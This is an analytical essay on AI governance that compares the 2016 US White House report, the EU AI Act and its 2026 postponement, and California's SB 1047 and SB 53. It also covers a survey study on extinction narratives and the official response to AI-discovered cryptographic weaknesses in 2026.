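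Some of the written responses confused loss of control with other subjects. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that people who feared rogue AI were assuming a conscious machine with a will of its own. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language because nobody could quantify the risk. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was more helpful: it thought most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but suggested asking whether AI systems in some settings should act more slowly, or on a smaller scale, so that people could oversee them. Officials could have studied that question without taking a view on superintelligence.

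The report came close to setting triggers for government action. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone that might show general AI was approaching: a system that handles broad, untidy tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does; a single method that replaces several specialised ones; and a system that applies what it has learned to new kinds of problem. The subcommittee's duties included watching for important milestones, but nobody set thresholds for them or decided what the government would do when AI reached them. By 2020 a single language model could translate, summarise and answer questions with little or no extra training. This arguably met the second and third milestones, but no rule required anyone to reconsider the judgement of 2016. The house-cleaning robot would have been a poor indicator, because AI learned to write software long before it could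 do housework.

Some critics thought the report was too cautious. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) mocked its remark that many people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. The administration took job displacement more seriously. In a second report, published in December, the White House (2016) said it expected automation to disrupt the livelihoods of millions of Americans. A new president took office in January 2017, and in March his treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen".

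Given the evidence available in 2016, it was reasonable to rank general AI below discrimination and jobs, but it was a mistake to leave no instructions for changing the ranking.

### The EU's product-safety law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and treated AI mainly as a matter of product safety. EU law already required manufacturers of toys, lifts and medical devices to show that their products were safe before selling them. The Act applied the same approach to AI and sorted systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and placed strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Chatbots mostly had to tell people they were talking to a machine.

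This framing put discrimination in automated decisions near the top of the European agenda but left out AI without a fixed use. A general-purpose model can write a job advertisement, rank the applicants or help a hacker, and its developer may not have intended any of these uses. EU governments began to discuss the gap in late 2021, and the release of ChatGPT a year later made it hard to ignore. Companies lobbied over who should be responsible for the new duties, although *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance* (Heymans and Heyman, 2024) found that researchers still lack good methods for tracing such influence.

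The final text, agreed in December 2023, added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers have extra duties if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In July 2025 a voluntary code of practice listed four such risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Three of the committee's eight questions therefore entered European regulation through an addition to a law written for other purposes.

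*Pinning Down an Octopus* (Tomić and Štimac, 2025) traces part of the difficulty to the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers almost any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition establishes which systems regulators have authority over but does not divide the problem into parts they can examine, so the Act's risk categories have to determine both what the law regulates and how strictly. A fault shared by many low-risk products, such as biased data in consumer apps, can escape attention. A new kind of system that fits none of the categories needs new articles in the Act, as general-purpose models did.

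Tomić and Štimac would start from three components that they consider permanent features of every AI system. They drew on several problem-structuring methods, including Checkland's, and identified nine issues within the components:

| Component | Issues for regulators |
|---|---|
| Decision model | Whether the statistical model suits the task; how its results become decisions, and who oversees them; the quality of the training data |
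| Data | How developers handle training data; privacy and security in use; transfer and sharing |
| Interface | Honest design; access for people with disabilities; protection of children and other vulnerable users |

They compare this to defining an octopus by its three hearts and eight limbs instead of its colour, which changes. They read the Act as dealing with each of the nine issues only in part. For example, it requires developers to check training data for bias but contains little about bias that appears after training.

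Their list would help a regulator with two of the committee's questions, discrimination and AI companions, but it would have helped much less with general-purpose AI. None of the nine issues concerns what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or advising on a weapon, or how much power its owner gains. The components of AI systems may stay the same, but changes in their capabilities between 2021 and 2023 disrupted the law. Tomić and Štimac based the framework on five interviews and more than 20 policy documents, and accept that others might add a component such as infrastructure.

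In July 2026 the EU postponed the part of the Act that it had designed first. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will now begin on 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, instead of August 2026 and August 2027. The Commission argued that companies could not comply without technical standards, which were late. It was also under pressure to make European industry more competitive. Opponents saw the delay as a retreat from protecting people's rights.

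As a result, the duties added late, for developers of general-purpose models, took effect in August 2025, before the high-risk duties in the original proposal. The high-risk duties, meant in part to protect job applicants from biased hiring systems, will not apply until at least December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. The Commission had first wanted them to start once the standards were ready, with the new dates as a final limit. That would have been a kind of trigger, but the bodies that were already late would have controlled it. The amendment instead uses fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around and harder to extend unnoticed.

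The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, starting in December 2026. Legislators can evidently still act quickly when a harm is easy to describe and hardly anyone defends it.

### California's change of question

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes caused by the most expensive AI models. One of its sponsors was linked to the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a public warning about extinction from AI the year before. The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. It covered mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from causes such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but did not address discrimination, jobs or children.

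The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The second objection resembles the EU's original approach of regulating uses of AI, but European legislators had moved towards regulating powerful models less than a year earlier.

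Newsom then asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, drew lessons from three historical cases. Tobacco companies had known about the dangers of smoking long before lawsuits made their documents public. Oil companies' scientists had predicted global warming with some accuracy while the companies publicly questioned it. The designers of the early internet made choices, especially about security, that were very hard to reverse. The report did not support or oppose any bill.

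The group concluded that governments should require more openness from developers, protect whistleblowers, encourage outside testing and collect incident reports. Its choice of histories made this conclusion likely, because two of the three involved companies hiding what they knew, and disclosure is the obvious remedy for that. If the group had given civil aviation or nuclear power the same prominence, it might have considered licensing more seriously, since governments control what operators in those industries may do as well as what they must report. Committees that learn from past cases should ask why their advisers chose them.

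Wiener used much of the report in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Has the developer taken enough care to prevent a catastrophe? | What is the developer doing about catastrophic risk, and who learns of it when something goes wrong? |
| Before release | Follow a written safety plan, and hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model |
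| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | No such duty |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Enforcement | The attorney general could sue over serious harm | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the law's rules |

SB 53 still addresses catastrophes and applies to models above a certain size, so Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 explain little of the difference between the two bills. SB 53 instead changed the duty on developers, who have to describe their precautions, but the state does not judge whether those precautions are good enough. This is close to an accommodation in Checkland's sense, because it gave information to people who feared catastrophe while sparing those who feared regulation from liability. It also fits the argument that weak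 evidence can justify rules that produce better evidence, which is one answer to the evidence dilemma.

The drawback of the compromise is that a developer could publish an honest account of a serious danger and release the model anyway. Whether that matters depends on what officials do with the information. SB 53 at least requires yearly reviews starting in January 2027. The state's emergency office must publish a summary of incident reports, and the state's technology department must advise on whether the law still covers the right models and developers. Neither has to recommend stronger duties if the reports are alarming, so that would be left to the legislature.

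### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics of bills such as SB 1047 often argue that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. All participants then said how much various risks worried them.

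The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group was considerably more worried about present harms than about catastrophe. The samples were large enough that a substantial drop in concern about present harms would probably have shown up.

The finding applies to people's opinions shortly after they read a few headlines. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee that spends a month on one inquiry has a month less for others. The experiments could not measure that loss of time, or the effect of years of news coverage.

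Legislative records are a more direct but cruder test. In autumn 2023, a few months after the public warning about extinction, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine private forums on AI. One dealt with "doomsday scenarios" and alignment, and the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, his office said that 17 other bills on generative AI had become law in the previous 30 days, several of them about deepfakes. Colorado had passed a law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, though it later postponed the law's start date. In the first half of 2026, American states passed far more laws on companion chatbots than on the most powerful models.

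Legislators have clearly given present harms plenty of attention. These counts do not rule out the possibility that talk of catastrophe distracted them, because nobody knows how many laws on present harms would have passed without it. A better test would be whether committees spent less hearing time on discrimination or child safety, relative to other subjects, after a surge in news about existential risk than before it. No published study seems to have tested this.

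Specialised bodies offer better evidence of crowding out, because they have a fixed staff and a narrow remit. Britain's AI Security Institute and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both stopped covering bias to concentrate on other risks. Both decisions were deliberate, so "distraction" may be the wrong word, but bias still gets less attention if no other body takes it up.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

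Much of the encryption that protects banking, messages and official secrets depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, and replacing the method can take years, whereas a flaw in a single program needs only one repair.

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the national cyber director announced that AI companies had found weaknesses of this second kind in "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government, and their statement did not identify the affected methods. Britain's National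 Cyber Security Centre, briefed by the NSA, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Earlier lists of AI risks had included cybersecurity. In its 2016 report, the White House expected AI to help both attackers and defenders, and hoped it would make good security much cheaper. The experts in the MIT Delphi study rated cyberattacks and weapons among the most severe risks. But an official could not tell from a heading as broad as "cyberattacks" that they should find out which hospitals could replace their encryption, and how soon.

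Warnings in 2026 mostly concerned attacks on software and infrastructure. In June the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told organisations to prepare for attackers who would use AI to exploit software flaws, and said that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026)). In August more than 100 companies gave a similar warning about hospitals and water treatment plants (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). The following week OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it limited the most powerful features to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

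The slowest trajectory in the British government's scenarios ruled out AI making breakthroughs on its own, so a planner who relied on it had little reason to ask whether AI might discover new mathematics for breaking codes.

A public warning about cryptography itself came on 28 July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other applied to a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. A legislative committee with a trigger for "AI improves on the best known attack against a major encryption method" would have reopened the question that day, four months before the government's announcement. Few people outside the field treated the news as a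 reason for alarm. A cryptographer quoted by Willison (2026) thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already replacing its encryption.

That replacement had begun because a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first "post-quantum" standards in 2024, so the government could recommend an existing remedy when the AI discoveries came. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that operators of national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. This case fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because specialists had prepared the proposal years earlier for another purpose. It also fits robust decision making, because the same measure protects against both quantum computers and these AI discoveries.

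A simple rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows why speed still matters. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, an organisation needs *y* years to change its encryption, and attackers will be able to break the old method in *z* years. The organisation is already too late to protect some of its data if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Criminals can copy encrypted records now and read them later, so if a hospital must keep records secret for 20 years and needs five years to switch to new encryption, the old method has to stay secure for 25 years. AI may have shortened the time the old method will stay secure by an unknown amount. OpenAI and Anthropic have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Public bodies with old equipment will find it much harder to speed up their switch. The committee originally asked whether defenders could repair flaws before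 attackers used them, and this episode suggests also asking how long each essential service would need to replace its encryption.

The new standards may need replacing one day too. The companies say their findings do not affect NIST's standards, which depend on different mathematics. But HAWK was also a post-quantum design, and AI weakened it. Organisations therefore need systems that let them change the encryption method again without rebuilding everything.

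### Who decided what the public would learn

The government first responded in private. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the administration since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared that China would steal it. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of it as sensible planning.

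Accounts of the request conflict. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already stopped some of the companies' research and proposed rules for the rest. But on 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) said the agency was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause. The companies' statement mentions restricted access and tighter security, but no pause.

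There is a reasonable case for keeping the details secret for a time, since a published method would help attackers before most organisations had switched. The case for stopping the research is weaker. Soghoian calls stopping it unwise and unlikely to work, and the companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. If foreign laboratories are close to the same discoveries, a pause would deprive defenders of that time and gain little. A pause might help if those laboratories are far behind and likely to steal the work, but outsiders cannot tell which is true.

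The public warnings were also confusing. The joint statement of 2 December found no "immediate and widespread threat", but a separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat", as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always*. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off. A reader who saw only one would have missed half the message, as British consumers did with Southwood's report on mad cow disease. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but urged businesses to switch quickly anyway. Soghoian would rather have NIST speak for the government, with independent cryptographers briefed and free to explain the findings. NIST sets the civilian standards, whereas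 the NSA also breaks codes and so has some interest in knowing about weaknesses that others do not.

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists the eight large technology companies that supported the call to switch, including both companies that had made the discoveries. Officials and companies so chose the question, judged the evidence and selected the remedy among themselves. They seem to have acted on a credible warning before any known harm. But VandeHei's account of the months before the announcement mentions no congressional committee, and the public cannot check whether the government's response was proportionate.

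A committee with security clearance could ask three cryptographers with no ties to the companies or the NSA to examine the findings in private. The cryptographers could try a working attack on a test key, or check the mathematics if no such attack exists yet. The committee could then publish their answers to three questions without helping an attacker: whether the findings are correct, how many years hospitals and utilities have left, and whether the government asked anyone to stop looking.
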